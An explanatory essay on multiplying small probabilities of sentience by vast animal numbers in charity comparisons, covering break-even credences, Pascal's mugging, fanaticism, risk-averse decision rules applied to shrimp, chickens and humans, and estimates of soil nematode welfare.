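# Small chances of sentience multiplied by vast numbers in expected-welfare calculations

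## Doubtful sentience in an expected-welfare calculation

An expected-welfare calculation compares actions that affect different kinds of beings, some of which may not be able to feel anything. It multiplies the number of beings an action reaches by the probability that beings of that kind have feelings and by how much each would gain if they do. Researchers who advise donors use the method to compare, for example, malaria nets for people with more humane slaughter for farmed shrimp.

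The method tends to favour small animals, because the animals whose feelings are most in doubt are usually also the most numerous. In *Prioritizing animals of uncertain sentience*, Clatterbuck, a philosopher at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, cites estimates that farming kills 300 million cows, 70 billion chickens, 300 to 620 billion shrimp and more than a trillion insects a year. Wild invertebrates are far more numerous than farmed animals, and microbes more numerous still. When a group is large enough, even a small chance that its members feel something can rank it above humans. Some philosophers conclude that people have their priorities badly wrong, while others think a method that leads to this conclusion must be faulty.

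### The formula and the break-even credence

Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A creature might recoil from heat without feeling pain, so behaviour alone does not show whether it is sentient, and scientific theories disagree about which beings are. In *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, Sebo (2023) points out that some theories of consciousness limit it to certain animals, while panpsychists hold that everything has a little consciousness, including microbes. A careful person therefore assigns a credence, or probability, to the claim that a certain kind of being is sentient.

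The other technical term is welfare range: the gap between the best and the worst a being can feel at a time, usually stated as a fraction of the human gap, on the supposition that the being is sentient. With these in hand the formula is short:

expected welfare = number affected × credence in sentience × welfare change per individual if sentient

Each factor is easy to get wrong. The number affected is the number an action would help or harm, which may be far smaller than the number alive. A trillion worms under a field add nothing to the sum if nobody knows how to improve their lives. The welfare change depends on how long it lasts and on the animal's welfare range. An animal whose range is a thousandth of the human one cannot gain more than that at any moment. The welfare change is also conditional on sentience, so reducing it because the animal probably feels nothing counts the same doubt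 twice, since the credence already covers it.

Clatterbuck's formula includes a second term for the case in which the animals are not sentient. That term is zero because animals that feel nothing would not benefit. She also assumes that the action is certain to work, which a real charity could not assume.

Most people cannot say whether their credence in the sentience of an insect is 3 percent or 8 percent. Often they do not need to. It is enough to know the break-even credence, the level at which helping the doubtful group and helping the certain group have equal expected welfare. Humans are certainly sentient, so their side of the comparison is just their number times the gain to each. Setting the two sides equal and solving for the credence gives:

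break-even credence = (humans affected × gain per human) ÷ (small animals affected × gain per small animal if sentient)

Suppose one programme would help 1,000 humans and another, at the same cost, would help a trillion small animals, each able to gain one millionth as much as a human. If the gain to one human is one unit, the humans gain 1,000 units and the animals, if sentient, gain 10^12 × 10^-6, or a million units. The break-even credence, at which both programmes have the same expected gain, is 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or one in a thousand. By this arithmetic, somebody who thinks the animals have a one-in-a-hundred chance of being sentient should help them, because their expected gain is ten times that of the humans. At one in ten thousand, the humans' expected gain is ten times that of the animals.

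The break-even probability is inversely proportional to the number of animals. With a billion of the same animals it is 1, so even certainty that they are sentient would only produce a tie. With 10^15 it is one in a million, and with 10^18 it is one in a billion.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, do a similar calculation for the whole planet. They imagine a citizens' panel that gives each species seats in proportion to its likelihood of sentience, times its degree of sentience, times its population. There are about 10^19 insects. If insects are 10 percent likely to have a millionth of a human's sentience, they would get roughly a hundred seats for every human seat. With eight billion humans, the two groups would get equal seats at a credence of about one in 1,250. But this compares whole populations, and a donor can do far less for 10^19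 insects than for a village.

### Why large numbers do not average the doubt away

An insurer that covers a million houses, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of burning down this year, can be confident that about a thousand will burn. The chances that each of a trillion small animals is sentient are not independent in this way, so a one-in-a-thousand credence in their sentience does not imply that about a billion of them are sentient.

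The doubt is about the kind of animal as a whole, so either all of these animals are sentient or none is. Clatterbuck builds this into her model, which has two possible states for each species and treats all its members as alike. At a credence of one in a hundred, in the worked example, the animals' expected gain is ten times the humans', but there is a 99 percent chance that the money spent on them does no good to anyone. Doubling the number of animals doubles the possible gain without changing that 99 percent chance.

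A 1 percent chance of helping a trillion animals has the same expected value as a certainty of helping ten billion. Whether a sensible person should be indifferent between the two is a separate question, and much of the disagreement about small animals depends on it.

Spreading money over several kinds of animal might reduce the risk of helping no sentient animals. Clatterbuck describes a donor who divides his giving among shrimp, honeybees, black soldier flies, mealworms and silkworms, with a credence of one in ten that each is sentient. If the five probabilities are independent, the chance that at least one kind is sentient is about 41 percent. Her donor adds them up and gets 50 percent, which is slightly too high. But they may well not be independent. If sentience evolved separately in different lineages, learning about bees reveals little about shrimp. If it is hard to evolve and passes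 down from common ancestors, then probably all invertebrates have it or none do, and the chance that at least one kind is sentient falls to nearly one in ten. Theories of consciousness also link the credences, since anyone who came to accept panpsychism would have to revise all five at once.

### Three principles for acting under the doubt

*The Moral Problem of Other Minds* (Sebo, 2018) distinguishes three principles for treating a being that may or may not be sentient. An incautionary principle permits people to treat the being as not sentient. A precautionary principle requires them to treat it as sentient. An expected value principle requires them to multiply their credence that it is sentient by the moral value it would have if it were sentient.

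The worked example shows how much these differ. Its figures are in units of welfare, where one unit is the gain to one human.

| Principle | 1,000 humans | 10^12 animals, credence 1 in 100 | 10^12 animals, credence 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incautionary | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Precautionary | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected value | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 |

Only the expected value principle multiplies welfare by the credence. The other two principles replace the credence with 0 or 1, so a better estimate of the chance of sentience doesn't change their results. The precautionary principle gives large numbers even more influence than the expected value principle does. In the last column, the humans have the larger total under the expected value principle, but under the precautionary principle the other group's total is a thousand times theirs.

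People also use the word "precaution" for ordinary expected-value reasoning. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong's test is that a distinctively precautionary rule must sometimes recommend giving up more than the expected loss. Giving up one unit to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing a thousand looks cautious, but the expected loss is ten units, so expected value alone justifies it. Giving up ten units to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing five hundred would need a precautionary rule, because the expected loss is only five. They argue that such a rule, taken literally, also runs into trouble because some possible harms exclude each other (a victim cannot both die now and feel pain later), so no one can act as if all of them will happen.

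Sebo judges both the precautionary and the expected value principles more plausible than the incautionary one. An example from *Moral Circle Explosion* shows why. Suppose a person is 90 percent confident in a theory on which plants are not sentient and 10 percent confident in a theory on which they are. It seems wrong for that person to act as though the second theory had been refuted. This is a good argument against ignoring a 10 percent chance, but it is less obviously an argument against ignoring a chance of one in a trillion.

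### What the multiplication assumes about morality

The calculation also depends on moral premises. It must be possible to add up welfare across individuals, compare it between species and trade it off, so that a large enough gain to one group makes up for a loss to another. More total welfare must also be better. Classical utilitarians accept all of these premises, but many other people reject at least one.

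A strict Kantian, who locates moral value in rationality, finds much less to value in a shrimp, whatever it feels. A contractualist may find extra value in people's relations with one another. Biocentrists hold that biological needs count whether or not anyone feels them, so plants matter even if they are certainly not sentient. Those who deny that only pleasure and pain are good or bad in themselves can also deny that a human's well-being is comparable to an ant's at all. On the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's capabilities approach, justice requires that every individual reach a threshold in various capacities, and benefits to one do not compensate for losses to another. Some philosophers deny that the world with the most total pleasure is the best one, and might, for example, care more about how the worst-off fare. Others agree that it is the best but deny that anyone has a duty to bring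 it about.

Hierarchicalists make a smaller change, multiplying human welfare by some extra weight because they hold that the same amount of suffering matters more in a human than in a shrimp. In the worked example, at a credence of one in a hundred, any weight above ten ranks the humans first again. Clatterbuck objects that nothing seems to determine whether the weight should be 2, 10 or 100, so people can pick whichever gives the verdict they started with. Another difficulty is that the weight is finite, so a large enough population of small animals overcomes it.

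The question also arises for non-utilitarians. Sebo argues that any theory with a duty to help others, or to avoid harming them, needs some way of choosing between a few large animals and a great many small ones when we cannot help both. But non-utilitarians need not choose by multiplying.

### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

The best-known objection to multiplying by very small probabilities is Pascal's mugging, a story that doesn't involve animals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, invented it because he was interested in how a machine would handle such a case. In his version, the mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people, according to the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* entry. Bostrom (2009) rewrote the story as a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging*.

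A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in exchange for a much larger sum tomorrow. Pascal refuses, and sensibly becomes more doubtful as the promised sum goes up. The mugger then claims to have magic powers. When asked, Pascal puts the probability that the mugger could and would keep any promise, however extravagant, at one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The offer is therefore worth 100 happy days in expectation, against one for the wallet. Pascal has committed himself to maximising expected value, so he hands the wallet over.

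Unlike Pascal's wager about God, the story involves no infinite quantities. Pascal's early replies are sound, because the offer never becomes attractive as long as his credence in the promise falls at least as fast as the promised prize grows. He loses once he names a single credence for every possible promise, whatever its size, because the mugger can then choose a prize large enough to make the offer attractive.

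Sebo calls the same result "Pascal's bugging" when the beings surely exist but are very unlikely to be sentient. He notes that the mathematics is the same as in a bet on a vast future population that will probably never exist. One difference that seems important is that the mugger makes up his number after hearing the credence, whereas biologists can estimate the number of microbes without knowing anyone's credence that microbes are sentient. We therefore have no reason to suspect that someone chose the number to produce the result, though we can still suspect that the credence is a guess.

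Philosophers call the general principle behind such cases fanaticism, the view that any sure good, however large, is worse than some tiny chance of a large enough good. In *Tiny probabilities of great value*, Kosonen defines it as the claim that for any probability p above zero and any finite utility u, there is some larger utility U such that a probability p of U, and otherwise nothing, is better than u for certain. She illustrates this with a series of charities. Charity A saves one life for certain. Charity B has a 1 percent chance of saving a thousand people, which is ten lives in expectation, and most people can see the case for it. Charity Z has a probability of 10^-26 of saving 10^27 lives. That is also ten lives in expectation, so someone who maximises expected value prefers Z to A as strongly as they prefer B to A, even though choosing Z lets one person die and almost certainly saves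 no one. There are serious arguments both for and against fanaticism.

### Moderate credences and minute ones

People discussing small animals often conflate the claim that moderate credences multiplied by large numbers give large totals with the claim that vanishingly small credences do too, if the numbers are large enough. The formula treats both cases the same way. For the animals in the worked example, ten billion at a credence of one in ten balance the thousand humans, and so do 10^21 at a credence of one in a trillion.

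But the first claim does not depend on fanaticism. People often act on one-in-ten chances, and a demolition crew would stop if it thought there was a one-in-ten chance that someone was inside the building. Clatterbuck stresses that the credences for shrimp and insects are nearer to 0.1 than to 0.000000001. Sebo thinks the real test of utilitarianism is beings whose chance of sentience is more like .000001 percent than 10 percent, and those cases closely resemble the mugging.

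The estimates also differ greatly in quality. A researcher who gives shrimp a one-in-ten chance of sentience might be wrong by a factor of three, which would change the result by the same factor. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish a one-in-a-trillion chance from a one-in-a-quadrillion chance, yet replacing one with the other changes the result a thousandfold. There is no clear boundary between these two kinds of estimate, and some of the most important cases fall between them. Rethink Priorities' *Risk Aversion in Wild Animal Welfare* describes the most abundant wild animals as having probabilities of sentience that are both relatively low and vague. Still, nothing so far gives a person who rejects fanaticism a reason to leave out an animal with a one-in-ten chance of feeling pain.

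## Farmed shrimp against humans: a one-in-ten chance under different attitudes to risk

Someone may think there is a one-in-ten chance that shrimp feel pain, accept that shrimp are very numerous, and still be reluctant to help them before people. They could reject the last step of the calculation, which ranks actions by their average result, or expected value. Clatterbuck explored this option in 2023 with a small model in which a donor can help either shrimp or humans at similar cost. She ranked the two programmes by expected value and then by rules that allow for risk, and found that the ranking depends on which kind of risk the donor wants to avoid.

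### The two programmes

The shrimp programme reaches 100 million farmed shrimp. If shrimp are sentient, each one's life contains slightly more bad than good and is worth -0.01 units, which the programme raises to 0. The human programme reaches 1,000 people and raises each from 10 units to 50. The credence in shrimp sentience is 0.1.

Clatterbuck made up these figures for illustration and chose them to favour the humans. Each human gains 4,000 times as much as each shrimp, and the 0.1 probability of shrimp sentience assumed here is much lower than Rethink Priorities' rough estimate. That estimate has a mean of 0.426 and a 90 percent interval from 0.2 to 0.7. She reports that the same general conclusions hold with more informed estimates for real programmes.

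Her totals include all the welfare in the example, not just the part the donor changes. When the donor does nothing, total welfare is -990,000 units if shrimp are sentient (-1,000,000 for the shrimp plus 10,000 for the humans) and 10,000 units if they are not. The expected value of doing nothing is therefore 0.1 × (-990,000) + 0.9 × 10,000, or -90,000.

Helping the shrimp removes the million units of suffering if they exist, so the total is 10,000 in both cases. Helping the humans adds 40,000 to each do-nothing total, giving an expected value of 0.1 × (-950,000) + 0.9 × 50,000 = -50,000.

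| Action | Total if shrimp are sentient | Total if they are not | Expected value | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | -990,000 | 10,000 | -90,000 | -180,000 |
| Help shrimp | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Help humans | -950,000 | 50,000 | -50,000 | -140,000 |

Helping humans adds 40,000 units for certain, while helping shrimp adds an expected one million units multiplied by the credence that shrimp are sentient. At a credence of one in ten, the shrimp programme has an expected value of 100,000 units, which is 60,000 more than the human programme. The two programmes have equal expected value at a credence of 0.04.

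### Aversion to the worst outcome

The last column of the table uses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, who holds that a reasonable person may give bad outcomes more weight than their probability. Take a bet on a fair coin that pays $200 on heads and costs $100 on tails. We can calculate its expected value by starting from the worst result, a loss of $100, and adding a 0.5 chance of doing $300 better, which gives $50. Buchak's risk-weighted utility is calculated the same way, but with a smaller number in place of the probability of doing better. In her working example, the person squares that probability, so 0.5 becomes 0.25. The bet is then worth -$100 + 0.25 × $300, or -$25, and the person turns it down.

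For the donor who helps humans, the worst result is -950,000, which happens if the shrimp are suffering. There is a 0.9 chance of a result one million units better. Squaring 0.9 gives 0.81, so the programme's risk-weighted value is -950,000 + (0.81 × 1,000,000), or -140,000. The same calculation gives -180,000 for doing nothing. Helping shrimp has only one possible result, so its value stays at 10,000.

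The shrimp programme's lead has grown from 60,000 to 150,000. Its break-even credence has fallen from 4 percent to about 2 percent, because squaring the 0.9 has the same effect as raising the credence in shrimp sentience from 0.1 to 0.19. On this accounting, spending money on shrimp is closer to insurance than to a gamble, as its opponents often call it, because it guarantees that the world does not contain a vast amount of shrimp suffering.

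This result depends on the assumption that farmed shrimp have bad lives. Suppose instead that the programme raised each shrimp from 0 to 0.01. The gain would be the same size, and helping the shrimp would still have the higher expected value, by 110,000 to 50,000. But the worst outcome of helping shrimp would now be that they feel nothing and the humans get no help, and under the squared weighting helping the humans would come out ahead, by 50,000 to 20,000. So a donor who wants to avoid the worst outcome has a much stronger reason to relieve suffering that may not exist than to provide pleasures that may not exist.

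Precautionary frameworks are similarly cautious, but they set a threshold at which a risk of causing suffering becomes excessive, and action is warranted once the evidence passes it. Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues (2025) discuss one for invertebrates, with four neurobiological and four behavioural criteria, in *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework*. Buchak's theory has no such threshold, and the bad outcome gets extra weight at every credence between 0 and 1.

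### Aversion to achieving nothing

Clatterbuck imagines a philanthropist called Jane who moves millions of dollars out of programmes against child malnutrition and into improving conditions at insect farms. Jane puts the probability that the insects are sentient at 0.01. A natural objection is that she has almost certainly wasted the money, and that spending it on the children would certainly have done some good.

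The protest reflects difference-making risk aversion, which gives extra weight to the chance that one's own action achieves nothing or does harm. To model it, Clatterbuck measures how much better each outcome is than what would have happened had the donor done nothing, and applies the squared weighting to those differences. The worst result of helping shrimp is now a difference of zero, and there is a 0.1 chance of a difference of one million. The donor treats that chance as 0.01, so the shrimp programme is worth 10,000. Helping humans makes a difference of 40,000 whether or not shrimp are sentient, so it is worth four times as much.

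The same squared weighting has produced opposite rankings because it was applied to total welfare in the world in one case and to the donor's contribution in the other. Only helping shrimp has a guaranteed result when the donor considers total welfare, while only helping humans does when the donor considers their own contribution.

At a credence of p, the shrimp programme is worth p² × 1,000,000 to the difference-making donor, which equals the human programme's 40,000 when p is 0.2. Expected value and difference-making risk aversion therefore disagree only for credences between 0.04 and 0.2. Clatterbuck's 0.1 falls in this range, but Rethink Priorities' mean estimate of 0.426 is above it. At that credence, the shrimp programme is worth about 181,000 even with the squared weighting, more than four times as much as the human one. Clatterbuck says in a footnote that a difference-making donor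 might still prefer the shrimp programme for this reason. So anyone who uses difference-making risk aversion to justify choosing the human programme also has to defend a credence below 0.2.

They could be more averse to failure instead, since the model doesn't require the donor to square the probability. At a credence of 0.1, any power above about 1.4 puts the humans first. At a credence of 0.426, the power has to be nearly 4. A donor who used that power would treat an even chance of success as about a one-in-fourteen chance, and would have to turn down many promising projects that help people.

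A donor who squares small probabilities is still a fanatic in the philosophers' sense, because some population is always large enough to outweigh the humans. Dividing the credence by ten multiplies the number of shrimp needed to match the humans by ten under expected value and by a hundred under the squared weighting. At a credence of one in a million, the donor would need to reach about 4 × 10^18 shrimp instead of 4 × 10^12, but even the larger figure is below the number of insects alive now.

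The worry about waste also applies to AI systems. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) notes that resources spent protecting AI systems that feel nothing could have protected sentient beings, and that restrictions on AI development could deprive many others of its benefits. Clatterbuck also thinks that moral consideration for non-sentient AI could do far more damage than money wasted on non-sentient shrimp. In her model, the shrimp donor's worst result is zero. If a mistake about AI can make things worse than doing nothing, the worst result is negative, which gives a difference-making donor a further reason to hold back.

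### Is the concern about the world or about the donor?

In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue that difference-making risk aversion is incompatible with pure benevolence. A benevolent person wants the world to be better, while someone with this attitude wants to be fairly sure of having improved it, and the two aims can conflict.

Their main argument uses a coin toss. Suppose that if nobody acts, the world will be worth 10 on heads and 0 on tails. Option A adds 10 either way. Option B adds nothing on heads and 30 on tails. The world is then equally likely to be worth 20 or 10 with A, and 10 or 30 with B. Anyone who cares only about how good the world is should prefer B, because it offers the same chance of 10 and an equal chance of 30 instead of 20. B stochastically dominates A, meaning it gives at least as high a probability of reaching any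 given level of value, and a higher probability for some levels. But under the squared weighting on differences, A is worth 10 and B is worth 0.25 × 30, or 7.5, so the difference-making donor picks A.

In another example, each of two donors can either save two lives for certain while causing some small harm, or take a risk that saves either four lives or none. The risks are linked so that exactly one donor would succeed. If both take the risk, four people live and nobody suffers the harm. But each donor dislikes the chance of personally achieving nothing, so both choose the safe option, which together also saves four lives but causes the harm twice. Greaves and colleagues suspect that people in this position really want their own lives to be meaningful, though they stop short of calling the preference immoral.

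Clatterbuck replies that we can object to Jane's decision without having any part in it, so the objection cannot just be about our own sense of achievement. She imagines 1,000 possible futures. Somebody who maximises expected value accepts an action that improves only one of them, provided it improves that one enough, while somebody else might think that the number of futures improved also matters in itself. She adds that, according to some moral theories, it also matters how a person's actions are related to good and bad results, such as whether the person caused a terrible event or failed to prevent it.

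I think this is a good answer to the charge of self-absorption, but not to the coin toss. Option A improves both possible futures and option B only one, so someone who counts improved futures may still choose A, even though B offers better prospects for the world.

To defend that choice, they have to hold that improving on the status quo has value beyond that of the resulting state. They also need a clear idea of what counts as doing nothing, and Greaves and colleagues assume there is one only for the sake of argument.

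Neither example shows that it is wrong to choose humans over shrimp in Clatterbuck's model. Helping humans gives a 90 percent chance of a total of 50,000, which helping shrimp can never reach, so the shrimp programme does not stochastically dominate the human one. And if shrimp feel nothing, every donor to shrimp fails, so one donor's success cannot make up for another's failure as it can with the two life-savers. The examples count against the general rule, but a donor could still choose humans over shrimp on other grounds.

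### Spreading the money over five species

A donor who dislikes failure might divide the money among several species whose sentience is doubtful, as Clatterbuck's donor does with five. He hopes for a 0.5 chance of helping at least one sentient animal, but the chance is only 0.41 even if the probabilities are independent, and that difference is enough to change the decision.

Suppose that each species offers the same opportunity as shrimp, so a fifth of the money produces 200,000 units if the species is sentient. The expected gain is 100,000 however the donor divides the money. Under the squared weighting, giving everything to shrimp is worth 10,000. Dividing the gift is worth about 35,000 if the five probabilities are independent, which is still less than the 40,000 from helping humans. The chance that at least one species is sentient would be 0.5, the sum of the probabilities, only if no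 two of the species could both be sentient. The divided gift would then be worth 0.25 × 200,000, or 50,000, which is more than helping humans.

With seven independent species the total rises to about 42,000, so diversification can in principle lead a difference-making donor to favor small animals again. But if shared ancestry means that either all five species are sentient or none is, the divided gift is worth 10,000, the same as an undivided one.

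### Aversion to poorly supported probabilities

Someone who has seen a coin land heads about half the time in 1,000 tosses and someone who knows nothing about the coin both give heads a probability of 0.5. Ambiguity aversion is a preference for acting on well-supported probabilities, like the first person's, over poorly supported ones, like the second's. Our credence in human sentience is high and very well supported, but we are unsure how confident to be that shrimp and insects are sentient.

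Clatterbuck draws on Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, to explain why this might matter. Rough estimates leave room for enormous payoffs because nobody has ruled them out, so a donor who ranks by expected value ends up favoring options that people know little about. Charities then have less reason to collect evidence that might narrow the range. A single average also doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is.

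She concludes that an ambiguity-averse donor should either help beneficiaries whose sentience is more certain or pay for research into invertebrate sentience, but she doesn't model this attitude formally. In its work on wild animals, Rethink Priorities uses a rule that averages the highest and lowest plausible expected values, giving more weight to the lowest. Suppose a donor's credence in shrimp sentience could be anything from 0.01 to 0.19, and the donor puts three quarters of the weight on the low end. The shrimp programme's gain is then 0.75 × 10,000 + 0.25 × 190,000, or 55,000, compared with 40,000 for the human programme. The human programme has the higher value only if the low end gets more than five sixths of the weight. With Rethink Priorities' interval of 0.2 to 0.7, the shrimp programme always has the higher value, since even the low end gives it 200,000.

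Greaves and colleagues point out a further difficulty that applies to ambiguity aversion in general. The usual argument assumes that the donor minds ambiguity about the difference the donation makes. A donor who instead minds ambiguity about how good the world will be should lean towards helping shrimp. In Clatterbuck's model, helping shrimp gives a total of 10,000 whatever the credence that shrimp are sentient. If the donor helps humans, the expected total depends on that credence and could be anything from 40,000 down to -140,000. Putting the same three-quarters weight on the worst case gives -95,000.

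Research is easier to justify. If a study could settle whether shrimp are sentient, the donor would help the shrimp in the one case in ten where they are and the humans otherwise. The expected gain would be 0.1 × 1,000,000 + 0.9 × 40,000 = 136,000 units, compared with 100,000 for helping the shrimp straight away. Knowing the answer would add 36,000 units, nearly as much as the entire human programme. This is an upper limit, because no real study will settle the question.

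Other kinds of risk aversion give donors less reason to fund research. Rethink Priorities argues that donors who fear the worst outcome already know that they should protect the most abundant animals, and a study is unlikely to produce evidence strong enough to change their minds. Donors who fear achieving nothing may notice that any single study will probably make no difference to any animal, though a large body of studies might.

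### Giving human welfare a multiplier

A donor can also keep maximizing expected value but count human welfare more heavily, as hierarchicalists do. Clatterbuck says that a factor of roughly three is enough to favor helping humans in this example, and the exact break-even factor is 2.5. With a factor of ten, helping humans has an expected value of 400,000, compared with 100,000 for helping shrimp.

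She objects that nothing determines the size of the multiplier, and also that it makes two identical experiences differ in value depending on who has them. Many people would give a dog's pain more weight than a pig's, and it is hard to see this as anything but bias. A hierarchicalist could answer that pain is worse for a being who will remember it and dread its return. But that is a reason to think the human loses more welfare, which the calculation already allows for, and it doesn't justify multiplying equal losses by different amounts.

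Difference-making risk aversion discounts shrimp because their sentience is uncertain, so it differs from hierarchicalism even though the two can look like the same bias. In the comparison of shrimp with humans, squaring the credence that shrimp are sentient has the same effect as multiplying human welfare by one divided by that credence. The multiplier is 10 at a credence of 0.1, a little over 2 at 0.426, and 1 if shrimp are certainly sentient. New evidence of shrimp sentience therefore shrinks the discount and can eventually remove it, whereas a hierarchicalist may accept that shrimp suffer and still give them a tiny weight.

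Clatterbuck admits that people might choose their risk weighting as freely as their species multiplier, and she does not try to justify a particular one. But donors can at least check a risk weighting for consistency. A donor who squares the probability of success for shrimp should do the same for a vaccine project or a political campaign, and most donors have some idea of what risks they would take in those cases. This check makes it harder to choose a weighting just to avoid helping shrimp, though it doesn't show which weighting is right.

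### Chickens

Donors who put humans before shrimp because of the risk of failure may dislike what the same reasoning implies about chickens. Clatterbuck adds a programme that reaches a million chickens and raises each from -1 to 1. She gives a credence of 0.9 that chickens are sentient, and assumes that they are if shrimp are. The probability is then 0.1 that humans, chickens and shrimp are all sentient, 0.8 that only humans and chickens are, and 0.1 that only humans are.

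| Action | Expected value | Weighted against the worst outcome | Expected difference made | Weighted against making no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | -990,000 | -1,170,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Help shrimp | -890,000 | -980,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Help chickens | 810,000 | 650,000 | 1,800,000 | 1,620,000 |
| Help humans | -950,000 | -1,130,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |

Two of these figures correct apparent errors in Clatterbuck's arithmetic. She gives -1,279,900 for doing nothing in the second column and 810,000 for helping chickens in the last, but her formulas yield the numbers shown here. Helping chickens ranks first in every column with either set of figures.

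Chickens rank first because they are both numerous and probably sentient. The shrimp programme could do at most a million units of good and would probably do none, while the chicken programme has a 90 percent chance of doing two million. Clatterbuck did not model ambiguity aversion here either, but she doubts that the uncertainty about chickens is large enough to put humans ahead. Under the squared weighting, humans would rank above chickens only if the credence in chicken sentience fell below about 0.14.

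## Soil nematodes in the comparison of charities

Clatterbuck's model compared three groups, and chickens came first. But a reform that helps chickens also changes how much land farmers need to grow chicken feed, and enormous numbers of small animals live in the soil of that land. In 2025 Vasco Grilo, who publishes cost-effectiveness estimates on the EA Forum, started adding these animals to the totals for well-known charities. By his estimates, the charities changed the welfare of soil animals far more than that of the people or chickens they were trying to help, so the effects on soil animals alone determined the ranking.

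Most of the soil animals in his first estimates are nematodes, which are tiny roundworms, and the rest are mites and springtails. No charity on his list sets out to help or harm them. They are included because land use affects how many of them exist, so they can count for a great deal even though nobody knows how to treat a nematode well.

### From a dollar to a nematode

*Cost-effectiveness accounting for soil nematodes, mites, and springtails* (2025) first estimates how many nematodes live in the world's soils. Ecologists had put the number in the top layer at about 4.4 × 10^20. One of them told Grilo that this probably covers 90 percent of the total, so he used 4.89 × 10^20, or about 60 billion for each living human.

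Next he needed a welfare range. Rethink Priorities had never estimated one for nematodes, so he extrapolated from the animals it did cover, using their numbers of neurons. He fitted two curves, one giving a nematode 1.5 × 10^-4 of a human's range and the other 5.6 × 10^-7, about 270 times less. Their weighted average on a logarithmic scale was 6.68 × 10^-6. He had scaled both curves to Rethink Priorities' figure for silkworms, which accounts for the chance that silkworms feel nothing, so the 6.68 × 10^-6 is an expected range that already includes the credence in sentience.

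Grilo also had to estimate how good or bad a nematode's life is. He used a guess from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, that a year in the life of a typical wild nematode is worth -67 percent of a year in the life of a perfectly healthy one. He measures welfare in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of human life in full health. A nematode-year then comes to about -4.5 × 10^-6 QALYs. By this estimate, the total welfare of the world's soil nematodes is negative and 306,000 times as large in magnitude as that of humanity.

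The last step in the calculation is land use. By his figures, cropland holds about 1.3 million soil animals per square metre, tropical grassland 3 million and temperate grassland 6.3 million. If a farmer turns a square metre of tropical grassland into cropland for a year, 1.73 million fewer soil animals live there. Given Gemini's guess about the quality of their lives, this reduction is worth 8.15 QALYs (years of healthy human life).

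GiveWell's top charities save a life for roughly $4,100, mostly in poor countries, where a newborn can expect to live about 65 years. Grilo assumed that each of those years brings 8,700 square metres of farmland into use, the average per person in low-income countries. A dollar then adds 0.0157 years of human life and 137 square metres of farmland for a year. The soil animals gain about 1,100 QALYs from that dollar, while the people gain about 0.012. (An additional person may well need less new farmland than the average, since farmers can also get more out of the land they have, but that would have to cut the figure enormously to change the comparison.)

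In July 2025, Grilo published *Debate*, a post addressed to organisations that use Rethink Priorities' welfare ranges, with slightly revised inputs. He estimated that campaigns to get hens out of cages benefit soil animals 28.2 times as much as they benefit chickens, because cage-free hens need more feed per egg. For campaigns to improve the lives of chickens raised for meat, the multiple was 444, and for GiveWell's top charities it was 87,600. He also estimated that buying beef helped soil animals 1.82 million times as much as it helped cows, and that Veganuary, which encourages people to try a vegan diet in January, harmed soil nematodes about 3,600 times as much as it helped farmed animals.

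He accordingly switched his recommendation from the Shrimp Welfare Project to a global health fund, which he thought would increase farmland more per dollar. He kept eating a plant-based diet because it was cheap and he could donate the savings.

### Whether their lives are good or bad

All of these results depend on the assumption that a nematode's life contains more bad than good. Grilo thought this only slightly more likely than not, and said he would not be surprised if nematodes had good lives. He used a bell curve centred on Gemini's estimate of -67 percent, with a 5th percentile of -567 percent and a 95th of +433 percent, which gives a 58.7 percent probability of a negative value. That probability follows entirely from a language model's guess and a spread that Grilo picked.

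If they do, more farmland means fewer good lives, and every verdict changes sign. GiveWell's charities would do immense harm and Veganuary immense good.

Uncertainty about an effect's sign doesn't make its expected value zero. Grilo gave an example to show this, in reply to the many readers who thought an effect of unknown sign should drop out of the calculation. In the example, a campaign gives farmed animals 1 QALY for certain. It also has a 30 percent chance of reducing nematode welfare by 1,000 QALYs, a 20 percent chance of increasing it by 1,000, and otherwise barely affects nematodes. The expected result is a loss of 99 QALYs. The arithmetic is correct, but the loss comes from the gap between 30 and 20 percent, and nobody has evidence about nematode lives that could support a gap of that size.

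The general arguments don't settle much either. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 1995 that suffering probably predominates in species that produce far more young than survive. He and a co-author later found an error in his model, and the corrected version leaves open whether suffering predominates. Nick Laing, who debated Grilo under *Debate*, guessed that soil nematodes mostly live without the constant stress that prey such as deer or mice may feel. Michael St Jules pointed out in the same discussion that cropland has fewer animals partly because pesticides kill them, and that those deaths may be slower and worse than natural ones. He thinks even someone who cares mainly about suffering can't tell whether crops reduce it.

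If nematodes are sentient, Grilo's bell curve gives preventing one nematode-year an expected gain of 0.67 healthy nematode-years. A risk-averse donor who applies the squared weighting from the shrimp model would value the same prevention at about -1.0, because that weighting gives more weight to the chance of doing harm. The donor would value adding a nematode-year even lower, at about -2.4. Such a donor would prefer to leave nematode numbers unchanged, which is impossible for any programme that changes land use.

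Funding research looks better than acting now. If a donor could learn whether nematodes' lives are good or bad before deciding whether to prevent a nematode-year, they would prevent it only if the lives were bad, and the expected gain would rise from 0.67 to about 1.6. In 2025, Grilo called this question crucial and knew of no organisation working on it directly.

### Where the 6.8 percent came from

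Critics dismissed nematodes as too unlikely to be sentient. Grilo replied that Rethink Priorities itself had put the probability at 6.8 percent. People wear seat belts to guard against far smaller risks. However, very little supports the 6.8 percent estimate.

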